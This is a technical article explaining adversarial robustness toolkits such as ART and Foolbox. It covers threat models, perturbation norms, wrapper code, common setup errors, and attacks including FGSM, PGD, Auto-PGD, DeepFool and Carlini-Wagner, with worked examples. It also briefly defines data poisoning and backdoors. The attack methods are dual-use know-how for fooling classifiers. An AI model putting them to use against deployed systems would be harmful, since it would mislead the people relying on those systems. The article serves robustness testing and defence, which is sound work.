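# Adversarial Robustness Toolkits: How Machine Learning Models Are Tested Against Adversarial Inputs, and How This Differs from Fairness Testing

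## Adversarial inputs and the toolkits that produce them

Adversarial robustness toolkits are software libraries for attacking machine learning models. A developer connects a model to the library, chooses an attack and finds out how easily someone could change the model's output by tampering with its input. The two best known are the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which researchers at IBM began, and Foolbox, from the University of Tübingen. The toolkits mainly produce adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output, or one the attacker chooses. In most of the literature, the model is a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes such as "panda" and "gibbon", or "spam" and "not spam".

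The field's stock example, a panda mistaken for a gibbon, comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph of a panda and moved each pixel value up or down by 0.007, choosing whichever direction would most mislead GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to figures reprinted in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. A person sees no difference between the two pictures. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the change is too small for an ordinary 8-bit PNG file to store, so an attacker would have to feed the pixel values directly to the network, with no image file or camera in between.

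Goodfellow and his co-authors explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of *n* values by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the total shifts by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 input values, an average weight of 0.01 and steps of 0.007, the total shifts by 10.5, although no single value changes noticeably. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that these networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. The attack they based on this assumption needs little computation and fooled a range of models.

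### The threat model

Whether such a result matters depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call these goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) use the same division.

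Adversarial attacks differ in their goals. Let *C*(*x*) be the class that the classifier assigns to an input *x*, and let *y* be the true class. In an untargeted attack, the attacker needs an altered input *x′* that gets any wrong answer, so that *C*(*x′*) ≠ *y*. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class *y\** in advance and needs *C*(*x′*) = *y\**, which is harder. Some goals are narrower. Carlini and colleagues note that someone defending a malware detector cares about malicious programs that pass as benign, and hardly at all about benign programs flagged as malicious.

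*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the technical paper on ART, counts an untargeted attack as successful if it changes the model's original output, *C*(*x*). The first definition instead compares the new output with the true label, so an input that the model already gets wrong counts as a success without any change. Under ART's definition, the attacker must still change the output for that input, possibly to the right answer. Many papers avoid this problem by attacking only inputs that the model classifies correctly.

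Attackers differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has full access to it, including its parameters (the numbers set during training) and its gradients, which show how the output responds to a tiny change in each input value. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and some systems restrict this further by returning only a label instead of a probability for every class, or by limiting the number of queries. A grey-box attacker lacks the parameters but knows something else about the model, such as its architecture or training data. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a no-box attacker, who has neither knowledge of the model nor direct access to it, and includes computing effort among the things a threat model should specify.

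White-box testing is the usual choice. Carlini and colleagues defend it with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands black-box attackers, who can do less, but withstanding black-box attackers doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand white-box ones.

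### How large a change

Finally, the threat model specifies what the attacker may alter. An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. The threat model therefore usually sets a perturbation budget, ε, and an altered input counts only if its distance from the original is at most ε. This assumes that such a small change does not change the true class.

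The literature mostly uses four norms to measure the distance between an original input and an altered one. They can be compared using three changes to the input (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), which could represent three grey pixels on a scale from black (0) to white (1). Change A adds 0.03 to the first number and subtracts 0.04 from the third. Change B adds 0.04 to all three. Change C subtracts 0.50 from the third only.

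| Norm | What it measures | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many numbers changed | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The ℓ2 figure for A is the square root of 0.03² + 0.04², which is 0.05. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 allows A and B but not C. An ℓ0 budget of one changed number allows only C, which is the largest change by every other measure. On a full-sized image, an attacker with the ℓ∞ budget could faintly tint the whole image, while an attacker with the ℓ0 budget could turn a single pixel black.

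The appropriate size of a perturbation limit depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.007 on the panda image but 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper and people can still read the digits easily. For some data, a norm is the wrong kind of limit. A malware author, for example, does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still does its damage.

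Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets define a "highly limited" threat model that does not match real attackers well. They defend it on the reasonable grounds that a model which fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too, although a model that passes may still fail elsewhere.

A toolkit therefore tests a model only against a stated attacker with a given goal, knowledge and budget, and the result holds only for that attacker. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, the makers of a defence claim that it withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. Somebody who defeats it with ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 has learned something useful about the defence but has not refuted the claim, which covers only ℓ2 changes. Without a stated threat model, either no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness or any trivial one would.

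*Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on robots and other machines acting in the world, warns against comparing attack success rates when the threat models differ. A hidden trigger that steers a machine where the attacker wants it poses a different risk from a printed patch that makes the machine fail at its task, so a 60% success rate for one attack does not show that it is worse than the other at 40%.

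### Four threats, and ordinary bad luck

The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model. ART also covers poisoning, extraction and inference. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data to make the model worse or to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes behaviour the attacker chose. In extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and builds a copy from its answers. In inference, the attacker uses access to a trained model to learn private facts about its training data, such as whether it included a particular patient's record. ART 1.4, released in 2020, was the first version to handle all four threats, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*.

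Most attacks in these toolkits are still evasion attacks. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 open-source toolkits and classed 89.1% of the attacks they support as evasion.

Sensor noise, fog, poor light and image compression can change what a model receives without any attacker, and resistance to these changes is also called robustness. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish this non-adversarial kind from the adversarial kind by intent, since in the adversarial case somebody designs the change to mislead the model. The difference matters a great deal in practice because random changes mostly cancel out. In the linear model above, noise with an average of zero has an expected effect of zero on the sum, while the attacker's steps all push it the same way.

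Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise did little to protect networks against adversarial examples. Their network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. When they trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes, the error rate was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. All these figures come from a single fast attack, and stronger attacks were developed later, so the 17.9% makes the model look more robust than it is. The result for noise training is more reliable, because a stronger attack could only raise those networks' error rates.

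Random testing is poor at detecting rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for one. Running attacks is therefore useful even for people who don't expect to be attacked, because if a determined search finds no failure, one is unlikely to occur by chance.

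The toolkits sometimes group ordinary image corruptions with deliberately crafted inputs. Foolbox, for example, lists added noise, blur and loss of contrast among its attacks, and searches for the smallest amount of each that changes the model's prediction.

### From CleverHans to ART

The first library of this kind was CleverHans, which dates from 2016. Its contributors included researchers at Pennsylvania State University and Google Brain. In *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) observe that a model can score well under attack because it is robust or because the attack was badly written, and that nobody can tell which if every laboratory writes its own code. CleverHans provided shared reference versions of the attacks to make results comparable.

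The CleverHans team overstated what their toolkit could show when they told researchers that high accuracy in tests using it could be relied on to mean a robust model. Papernot, Goodfellow and others from the team also helped write *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which argues that running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough to establish that a defence works.

Foolbox followed in 2017. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, complained that the code for most published attacks was either unavailable or tied to one framework (the software, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, used to build and train models). CleverHans ran on TensorFlow, while Foolbox worked with six frameworks from the start and offered more than 15 attacks. CleverHans users typically fixed a budget and counted errors, but Foolbox searched for the minimal perturbation, the smallest change to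 an input that alters the model's output. Its makers considered this the most comparable measure of robustness. They admitted that finding the true minimum is close to impossible in practice, and advised running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that any of them found.

IBM Research laboratories in Ireland, California and New York developed ART, and IBM released it as open source in 2018. Foolbox's developers, Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), call it "conceptually inspired by the original Foolbox" in *Foolbox Native*. ART has a broader purpose, however. Nicolae and colleagues address developers who have to secure an application as well as researchers who compare attacks, so ART includes defences and the attacks to test them. Owotogbe and colleagues count 74 attacks and 37 defences in ART, against 55 attacks and no defences in Foolbox. Besides neural networks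 and images, ART supports decision trees and tabular data, the form much business data takes.

Later libraries tended to specialise. AdverTorch (2018) supports only PyTorch, for speed. TextAttack (2019) targets models that process text, where attacks change words or characters and a pixel budget doesn't apply. AutoAttack (2020) contains four attacks and is used only for evaluation.

IBM no longer runs ART alone. In the summer of 2020 it gave the toolkit to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's organisation for open-source AI projects, now called LF AI & Data. Sources disagree about the month because the handover happened in stages. According to Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic, the foundation's technical committee voted for it on June 18. SiliconANGLE's *IBM donates machine learning tooling to enable ‘responsible’ AI* (2020) reported on June 29 that the transfer was still under way, and the Linux Foundation's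 page for the project gives July.

IBM donated a fairness toolkit, AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), at the same time, and LF AI (2020) announced the two together as "Trusted AI Toolkits". Fairness evaluation tests whether a model treats groups unequally based on a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, or gives different results to similar individuals. It does not involve an attacker. The evaluator usually uses the inputs without altering them, and needs to know which group each person belongs to when comparing groups.

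## How ART and Foolbox connect to a model

An attack sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs, and a white-box attack also obtains gradients. PyTorch, TensorFlow and the other frameworks each have their own commands for this, so ART and Foolbox put the model in a wrapper, an object that has the same commands for every framework. The user has to describe the model correctly when building the wrapper. A mistake often produces a wrong score without an error message.

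### One run in ART

Suppose that someone wants to test a PyTorch network that sorts colour images of 32 × 32 pixels into ten classes. A slightly simplified run in ART looks like this:

```
network = load_trained_network()

classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
    model       = network,            # outputs raw scores
    loss        = CrossEntropyLoss(),
    input_shape = (3, 32, 32),
    nb_classes  = 10,
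    clip_values = (0, 1))             # permitted input range

print accuracy(classifier.predict(images), labels)     # clean accuracy

attack  = ProjectedGradientDescent(classifier, eps=0.03, eps_step=0.007)
altered = attack.generate(images)

print accuracy(classifier.predict(altered), labels)    # accuracy under attack
```

ART's wrapper for PyTorch models is `PyTorchClassifier`. Its `predict` method returns a row for each image and a column for each class. The entries can be raw scores (logits) or probabilities. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials in its row.

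White-box attacks also use `loss_gradient`. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model's output fits a given label, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label. Its gradient has the same shape as the image, so in this example it contains 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value. Each number shows how the loss would change if that value changed slightly. The fast attack from Goodfellow and his colleagues uses only the signs of these numbers.

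Another command, `class_gradient`, returns a separate gradient for every class, or 30,720 numbers in this case. The Jacobian Saliency Map Attack, which changes as few values as possible, uses these gradients to find the pixels that most raise the probability of the attacker's chosen class while lowering the others.

The `clip_values` setting gives the smallest and largest values an input may contain, and ART clips any altered value outside that range to the nearest limit. For tabular data, the user can set a separate range for each feature, since features such as age and income have different limits. The `preprocessing` setting holds one number to subtract from every input and another to divide the result by. The defaults, 0 and 1, leave the input unchanged.

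Users can also attach defences to the wrapper, such as JPEG compression, which may remove some of an attacker's fine changes. ART applies the defence before each prediction. Nicolae and colleagues explain that ART also computes gradients backwards through the defence, or approximates them if the defence has no usable gradient, so the attack targets the model and its defence together. If the user compresses the images outside the wrapper, the attack targets the model alone, and the defence may seem more effective than it is.

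`generate` returns the altered images in an array of the same shape as the originals. It doesn't indicate which ones fooled the model, so the last line of the run runs them through `predict`. The labels are deliberately left out of `generate`, so in an untargeted attack ART uses the model's own predictions as the starting labels. Nicolae and colleagues advise against supplying the true labels because of "label leaking", in which a simple attack leaves a trace of the correct label in the altered image and a model trained on such images can learn to predict the label from that trace.

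The 2018 paper places the wrappers in `art.classifiers`, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's current reference page places them in `art.estimators` and separates the basic wrapper from the parts that supply gradients, neural-network layers and decision trees. Code copied from the paper may therefore need changes.

### Why tree ensembles face fewer attacks

A decision tree compares one feature with a threshold at each branching point. For example, it might check whether an applicant's income exceeds 40,000. Raising the income slightly usually doesn't change the output, but the output jumps when the income crosses the threshold. The output is therefore a set of flat steps, and its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. Random forests and other tree ensembles have the same property, because combining flat steps produces more flat steps.

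ART's tree wrappers have `predict` but no useful gradients, so they don't work with white-box attacks that follow gradients. These attacks include the fast gradient attack, projected gradient descent (PGD, its repeated version), the Jacobian Saliency Map Attack and the attacks of Carlini and Wagner. The wrappers instead provide `get_trees`, which returns the trees themselves.

Black-box attacks can still be used on models whose output changes in steps, such as decision trees. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump can work from the predicted class alone, so flat steps do not stop them. Zeroth-Order Optimization estimates gradients by comparing the outputs for nearby inputs, which may be identical on a flat step, leaving it no gradient to use. ART also has an attack built for decision trees and a method for verifying the robustness of tree ensembles, both of which use the trees' structure.

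Testing a neural network with PGD and a random forest with HopSkipJump assumes attackers with different knowledge of the model. If the forest scores higher, the weaker attack may be the reason. Running the same black-box attacks on both would be a fairer comparison.

For a model whose internals the tester can't access, such as one behind a company's web service, ART has a wrapper that needs only a prediction function. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation, a table of recorded inputs and labels can replace the function, though an attack that generates new inputs will soon produce some that aren't in the table. Another wrapper hides a model's true gradients and estimates them from its predictions on randomly perturbed copies of the input, so a tester with full access to a model can simulate a black-box attack on it.

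### The same run in Foolbox

Foolbox's developers provide a complete example in Foolbox's *single_attack_pytorch_resnet18.py*. It attacks ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, using 16 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In shortened form:

```
network = resnet18(pretrained=True).eval()

model = PyTorchModel(
    network,
    bounds        = (0, 1),
    preprocessing = {mean: [0.485, 0.456, 0.406],
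                     std:  [0.229, 0.224, 0.225]})

print accuracy(model, images, labels)                  # clean accuracy

budgets = [0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1]
raw, clipped, success = LinfPGD()(model, images, labels, epsilons=budgets)

for each budget:
    print 1 - share of images with success = True      # robust accuracy
```

The model object serves much the same purpose as ART's wrapper. `bounds` corresponds to `clip_values`, and `preprocessing` holds the average and spread of each colour channel, which Foolbox uses to normalise images as ResNet-18 expects. The attack works on unnormalised pixel values between 0 and 1, and the budgets are in the same units.

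A Foolbox attack call takes a list of budgets and returns three things. `raw` holds the attack's own results for each budget, which may exceed that budget. `clipped` holds the same results after Foolbox has reduced any oversized changes to the permitted size. `success` is a table of true and false values with a row for each budget and a column for each image. The original example uses 13 budgets and 16 images, so its table has 13 rows and 16 columns. Each image accounts for 6.25 percentage points of robust accuracy, which is too coarse for comparing models but adequate for a demonstration.

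The example also computes robust accuracy a second way, by running the clipped images back through the model and measuring how far each differs from its original. The two sets of figures should match.

Foolbox runs the same attack code in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, a numerical framework from Google. The first version of Foolbox did this using NumPy, the usual Python library for arrays. NumPy cannot work directly with data on a graphics card, so attacks had to move data back and forth between NumPy and the framework. For Foolbox 3, Rauber and colleagues rewrote every attack with EagerPy, a library they developed that thinly wraps each framework's own arrays. To get the signs of a gradient, an attack calls EagerPy's `sign`, which calls the matching PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX function. The data stays in the framework, which also computes the gradients.

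Rauber and colleagues, whose Foolbox competes with ART, wrote in 2020 that ART still had the original Foolbox's speed penalty. That criticism no longer applies to every attack, because ART's developers have since added separate PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of some attacks, including PGD, alongside the NumPy ones. These versions recover the speed, but the developers have to maintain several versions of the same attack. EagerPy avoids this duplication.

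### Scope and current releases

Owotogbe and colleagues count 74 attacks in ART and 55 in Foolbox, but the two are closer for evasion attacks alone. The index of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation has 56 entries under evasion, including four for PGD (general, NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow). Foolbox's count is also inflated, because Foolbox has a separate class for each norm of some attacks, such as `LinfPGD`, while ART has one class with the norm as a setting.

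The two toolkits differ more in scope. ART includes defences, attacks for threats other than evasion, and wrappers for object detectors and speech recognition as well as classifiers. Owotogbe and colleagues list ART as a tool for both training and evaluation, and Foolbox for evaluation only. Someone with a random forest and a table of loan applications needs ART. Either toolkit works for an image classifier in PyTorch, but Foolbox makes it easier to test many perturbation budgets at once.

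ART 1.20.0 added support for YOLO object detectors from version 8 onward, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. It also added GREAT Score, a robustness measure that uses generative models. The developers removed support for TensorFlow 1 and for MXNet, an older framework, along with the attacks that existed only for them. The online documentation still lists both, so a user may follow its instructions for a wrapper that no longer exists.

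Version 1.20.1 followed on 7 July 2025 and was still the latest in June 2026 on Pepy, which counts Python package downloads. That version accounted for 62.8% of ART downloads over the preceding quarter, so more than a third were of older versions. Two evaluations that used ART may therefore have run different code, so a published result should give the version number.

Foolbox's latest release is 3.3.4. Rauber and colleagues test it with PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3, both several years old, and expect newer versions to generally work. Owotogbe and colleagues found no change to Foolbox's main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. They classed Foolbox as inactive and ART as active.

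### Setup errors that make a model look robust

A few checks catch many mistakes before anyone interprets a score. The user can first measure clean accuracy through the wrapper and compare it with the model's known accuracy. An Adversarial Robustness Toolbox notebook takes this measurement on 100 images before running any attack.

The next check is to run the attack with a budget of zero, which should leave accuracy unchanged. ART's developers changed PGD to accept a zero budget partly for this purpose, according to a changelog reproduced by Safety, a service that scans Python packages for vulnerabilities. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace any image with any other. If the model still classifies many images correctly at that budget, the attack isn't working, because of either the setup or a problem with the model's gradients.

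The attack budget must use the same scale as the images. A common budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, for images scaled from 0 to 1. If the images actually run from 0 to 255, that budget allows a change of only about a thirtieth of one grey level, which almost any model will withstand. Images can stay on the 0 to 255 scale if the user adjusts the budget. An example in *Source code for heart_library.estimators.classification.pytorch*, from the ART-based heart-library, declares a range of 0 to 255 and has the wrapper divide by 255, so the budget there should be 8.

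A less obvious version of this mistake occurs when the user normalises the images before passing them to the wrapper. For ResNet-18, normalising the red channel subtracts 0.485 from each pixel value and divides the result by 0.229. A budget of 0.031 applied to normalised values therefore allows a change of only 0.007 in pixel values, less than a quarter of what the user intended. The user can detect either mistake by comparing the smallest and largest values in the images with the declared range, and by converting the largest change in the altered images back into grey levels.

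If the user's code and the wrapper both normalise the pixels by dividing by 255, the network receives values between 0 and 0.004. Every image is then almost black, and the network will probably give nearly all of them the same class. No attack can change much, because even a budget of 1 moves the network's input by only 0.004. If the tester uses ART's definition of success, which is a change in the model's output, this useless model appears extremely robust, but its low accuracy on clean images immediately reveals the error.

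Applying ResNet-18's subtraction and division twice can do less obvious damage. A mid-grey red value of 0.5 becomes 0.07 after one pass and −1.83 after two, close to the −2.12 that represents black. The attack then targets a distorted version of the model, and the images it produces may not fool the real one. Foolbox's *FAQ*, written for an earlier version, lists mismatched preprocessing as a likely reason when a supposedly successful image doesn't fool the user's model. It suggests running the same images through the wrapper and directly through the model, with the model's normal preprocessing, and comparing the raw scores. They should match except for rounding.

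Leaving a model in training mode can make an attack less effective, because many networks behave differently during training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units, so the attack may compute its gradient on one version of the network and be tested on another. Batch normalisation rescales each image using the other images in the same batch. Neither effect protects the finished model, because both occur only in training mode.

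In PyTorch, calling `.eval()` switches the model to evaluation mode, as the first line of the Foolbox example does. ART's PyTorch wrapper has a `training_mode` setting for gradients, which is off by default. A user can check for dropout by sending the same batch through the model twice and comparing the outputs. This will not reveal batch normalisation, because the batch is the same both times, so the user can also compare the outputs for one image sent in two different batches.

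ART accepts either raw scores or probabilities from a model, but its developers recommend raw scores "to ensure attack efficiency". The Carlini and Wagner attack, for example, works by narrowing the gap between the score of the correct class and that of its nearest rival. Suppose two classes have raw scores of 20 and 0, and the attack narrows the gap to 15. It has covered a quarter of the distance, but the probability of the correct class has fallen only from 0.999999998 to 0.9999997. If the attack is given probabilities, the gradient is so close to zero that rounding may erase it, which stalls the attack and makes the model look robust.

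Outputs that all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each image are almost certainly probabilities. A persistently high loss is another sign. PyTorch's cross-entropy loss applies softmax itself, so the outputs of a network that already ends in softmax go through it twice. With ten classes, the second softmax cannot give any class a probability above about 0.23, so the loss never falls below 1.46, even on images the model classifies correctly with complete confidence. The usual fix is to remove the final softmax layer before wrapping the network.

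## How attacks search for adversarial inputs

Even if an attacker can only raise or lower each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image by a fixed amount, there are 2³⁰⁷² possible images, far too many to try. Attacks therefore use the model's gradients, scores or predicted classes to find promising changes.

### Two optimisation problems

Most evasion attacks try to solve one of two problems. Let δ be the change to an input *x*, so that the altered input is *x* + δ, and let ‖δ‖ be the size of the change by the chosen norm. In the fixed-budget problem, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss *L* the most:

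> maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the smallest-change problem, the attacker looks for the minimal perturbation:

> minimise ‖δ‖ subject to *C*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*

In both problems, every value of *x* + δ must stay within the permitted input range. In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises the loss for the chosen class *y\** in the fixed-budget problem and requires *C*(*x* + δ) = *y\** in the smallest-change problem.

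An image's minimal perturbation determines whether the model can withstand attacks on that image at any given budget. If the minimal perturbation is 0.02, the model withstands a budget of 0.01 and fails at 0.03. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for each budget, but it is usually faster and works well when the threat model already specifies the budget ε.

The fixed-budget problem uses the loss as a proxy for error, but with three or more classes, an image the model classifies correctly can have a higher loss than one it gets wrong. Suppose one altered image gets probabilities of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.30 for each of two others, while another gets 0.45 for the correct class and 0.55 for a wrong one. The model is wrong only about the second image, but the usual loss is higher for the first (0.92 against 0.80) because it depends only on the probability of the correct class. Some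 attacks avoid this by maximising the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score.

### A model small enough to solve by hand

For a linear model, both problems have exact answers. Take a classifier with three inputs:

> *f*(*x*) = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5*x*₃ − 0.2

The model predicts class 1 if *f* is positive and class 0 otherwise. At *x* = (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), *f* is 0.7, so the attacker has to lower it by 0.7. The smallest change to *x* that does this depends on the norm.

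| Norm | Cheapest change | Altered input | Minimal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | move all three inputs equally far | (0.40, 0.70, 0.20) | 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2 |
| ℓ2 | move each input in proportion to its weight | (0.33, 0.63, 0.33) | 0.7 / 2.29 = 0.306 |
| ℓ1 | move only *x*₁, which has the largest weight | (0.25, 0.50, 0.40) | 0.7 / 2 = 0.35 |

The three divisors come from the weights 2, −1 and 0.5. They are the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 3.5, their straight-line length, √(2² + 1² + 0.5²), which is about 2.29, and the largest absolute value, which is 2.

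The ℓ∞ divisor grows with every input the model uses, and Goodfellow and his colleagues used this to explain why tiny changes fool models with many inputs. Experiments on images fit this pattern. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared dozens of black-box attacks in *BlackboxBench* and found that the attacks succeeded less often on images with fewer pixels. Their explanation is that an attacker with fewer directions to move in has to travel further to reach another class.

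### The fast gradient sign method

The fast attack from Goodfellow and his colleagues, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient of the loss once and takes a single step:

> *x′* = *x* + ε × sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*))

A targeted attack uses the gradient for the chosen class and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that class.

In the linear example, raising the loss for class 1 means lowering *f*, so the attack decreases the first and third features and increases the second. Each 0.1 of step size lowers *f* by 0.35. A step of 0.1 gives (0.5, 0.6, 0.3), where *f* is 0.35 and the class is unchanged. A step of 0.25 gives (0.35, 0.75, 0.15), where *f* is −0.175 and the model predicts class 0.

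ART can also use FGSM to look for the smallest successful change, by raising the budget in steps until the class changes. With steps of 0.03, it would succeed here on the seventh try, at 0.21. The result can exceed the true minimum by up to one step on a linear model, and by more on a deep network because the attack searches along only one line.

For ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, Nicolae and colleagues replace the signs with the gradient divided by its norm. This gives the best direction for ℓ2 but not for ℓ1, because it spreads the change over all the inputs when only the one with the largest weight should change. On the linear model, their ℓ1 version needs a change of 0.467, a third more than the minimum of 0.35. Their paper also omits the minus sign from the ℓ1 and ℓ2 formulas for targeted attacks, so using the formulas as printed would push the input away from the target.

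### Why a deep network needs many steps

The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so a single calculation tells the attacker all there is to know. A deep network contains many units that switch on or off as the input changes, and each switch alters the gradient. Adding one such unit to the example shows what can go wrong:

> *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + 4 × max(0, *x*₂ − 0.55)

At the starting point, *x*₂ is 0.5, so the unit is off, the score is still 0.7, and the gradient is unchanged. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM moves to (0.3, 0.8, 0.1), as it would on the linear model. But raising *x*₂ past 0.55 switches the unit on, and any further increase raises *g*. The final score is 0.65, so the attack has lowered it by only 0.05.

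Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

> *x*ₜ₊₁ = project(*x*ₜ + α × sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

Here α is the step size, and "project" moves the result back within the budget if it has gone too far. For ℓ∞, it limits each value's change to ε. For ℓ2, it scales the whole change down to length ε.

With the same budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.1, PGD on the bent model goes as follows:

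| Step | Input | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.70 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.55 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.20 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.05 |
| 4 | (0.3, 0.5, 0.1) | −0.05 |

After the first step, the attack reverses the direction of *x*₂ because it has moved too far. In the fourth step, the other two inputs have reached the limit of their budget, so projection holds them there while *x*₂ moves back. This changes the predicted class, which FGSM failed to do with the same budget.

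PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget. Testers often run it several times from different points, because a search for higher loss may get stuck from one starting point but not from another. Nicolae and colleagues describe the projection as the main difference between PGD and an older attack, the basic iterative method. But their description of the older attack also includes the projection, and ART implements that attack as PGD with an ℓ∞ budget and no random start.

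### Choosing the step size

The bent model also shows why PGD's step size matters. If the budget is 0.27, the first and third inputs stop at 0.33 and 0.13. With steps of 0.1, *x*₂ then alternates between 0.5 and 0.6, and *g* between 0.025 and 0.125, for as long as the attack runs. An adversarial example exists, because *g* would be −0.025 at *x*₂ = 0.55, but the attack would need a smaller step to find it, such as 0.05.

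Auto-PGD (APGD), which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, adjusts its step size automatically, so the user chooses only the budget and the number of steps. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole permitted region, and records the input with the highest loss so far. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

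At each of these checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the highest loss has not risen since the previous checkpoint and the step size was not changed there. After halving, it restarts from the best input found so far. The early steps therefore explore widely, and the later ones refine the best result.

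APGD also uses momentum. Three-quarters of each move comes from the new gradient step and a quarter from the previous move, which reduces jumping back and forth. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two other attacks.

### DeepFool

DeepFool looks for the smallest ℓ2 change. It treats the model as linear around the current input, calculates the distance to each rival class and moves to the nearest. If *c* is the original class and *Z* are the raw scores, the estimated distance to class *k* is

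> |*Z*ₖ − *Z*_c| / ‖∇*Z*ₖ − ∇*Z*_c‖₂

The numerator is how far class *k* trails in score, and the denominator is how fast that gap can shrink as the input moves. DeepFool moves the input by the resulting distance in the direction that closes the gap, then recalculates from the new position. It stops when the class changes or it reaches the step limit, which was 100 in the experiments in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*.

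On the linear model, DeepFool's first step has size 0.7 / 2.29, or 0.306, and lands exactly on the boundary between the classes. Rounding could put the result on either side, so DeepFool enlarges the final change slightly. Enlarging it by 2% brings the change to 0.312 and *f* to −0.014.

On the bent model, the first step switches the extra unit on and leaves *g* at 0.33. A second step reaches the boundary, with a total change of 0.332. The true minimum is 0.319, at the bend. DeepFool adjusts its direction after each step but doesn't search for a shorter path, so its results are only upper bounds on the minimal perturbation.

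### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The attack of Carlini and Wagner searches for a small change and an error at the same time. Its ℓ2 version minimises a sum of two terms:

> ‖*x′* − *x*‖₂² + *c* × max(*Z*_y(*x′*) − max *Z*ᵢ(*x′*) + κ, 0)

The inner maximum covers all classes *i* other than *y*. The first term penalises large changes to the input. The second term penalises inputs until some other class's score exceeds the correct class's score by at least κ, at which point the term is zero. Any misclassification is enough when κ = 0, but a higher κ requires a more confident one and therefore a larger change.

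The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. In the linear example, *f* is the gap between the classes. If *c* is 0.1, the minimum lies where *f* is still 0.44, because changing the input further would increase the term for the size of the change by more than it would reduce the term for *f*. If *c* is 0.2, *f* falls to 0.175 at the minimum. The minimum doesn't reach the boundary until *c* is about 0.267, where the change is 0.306, the same as DeepFool found.

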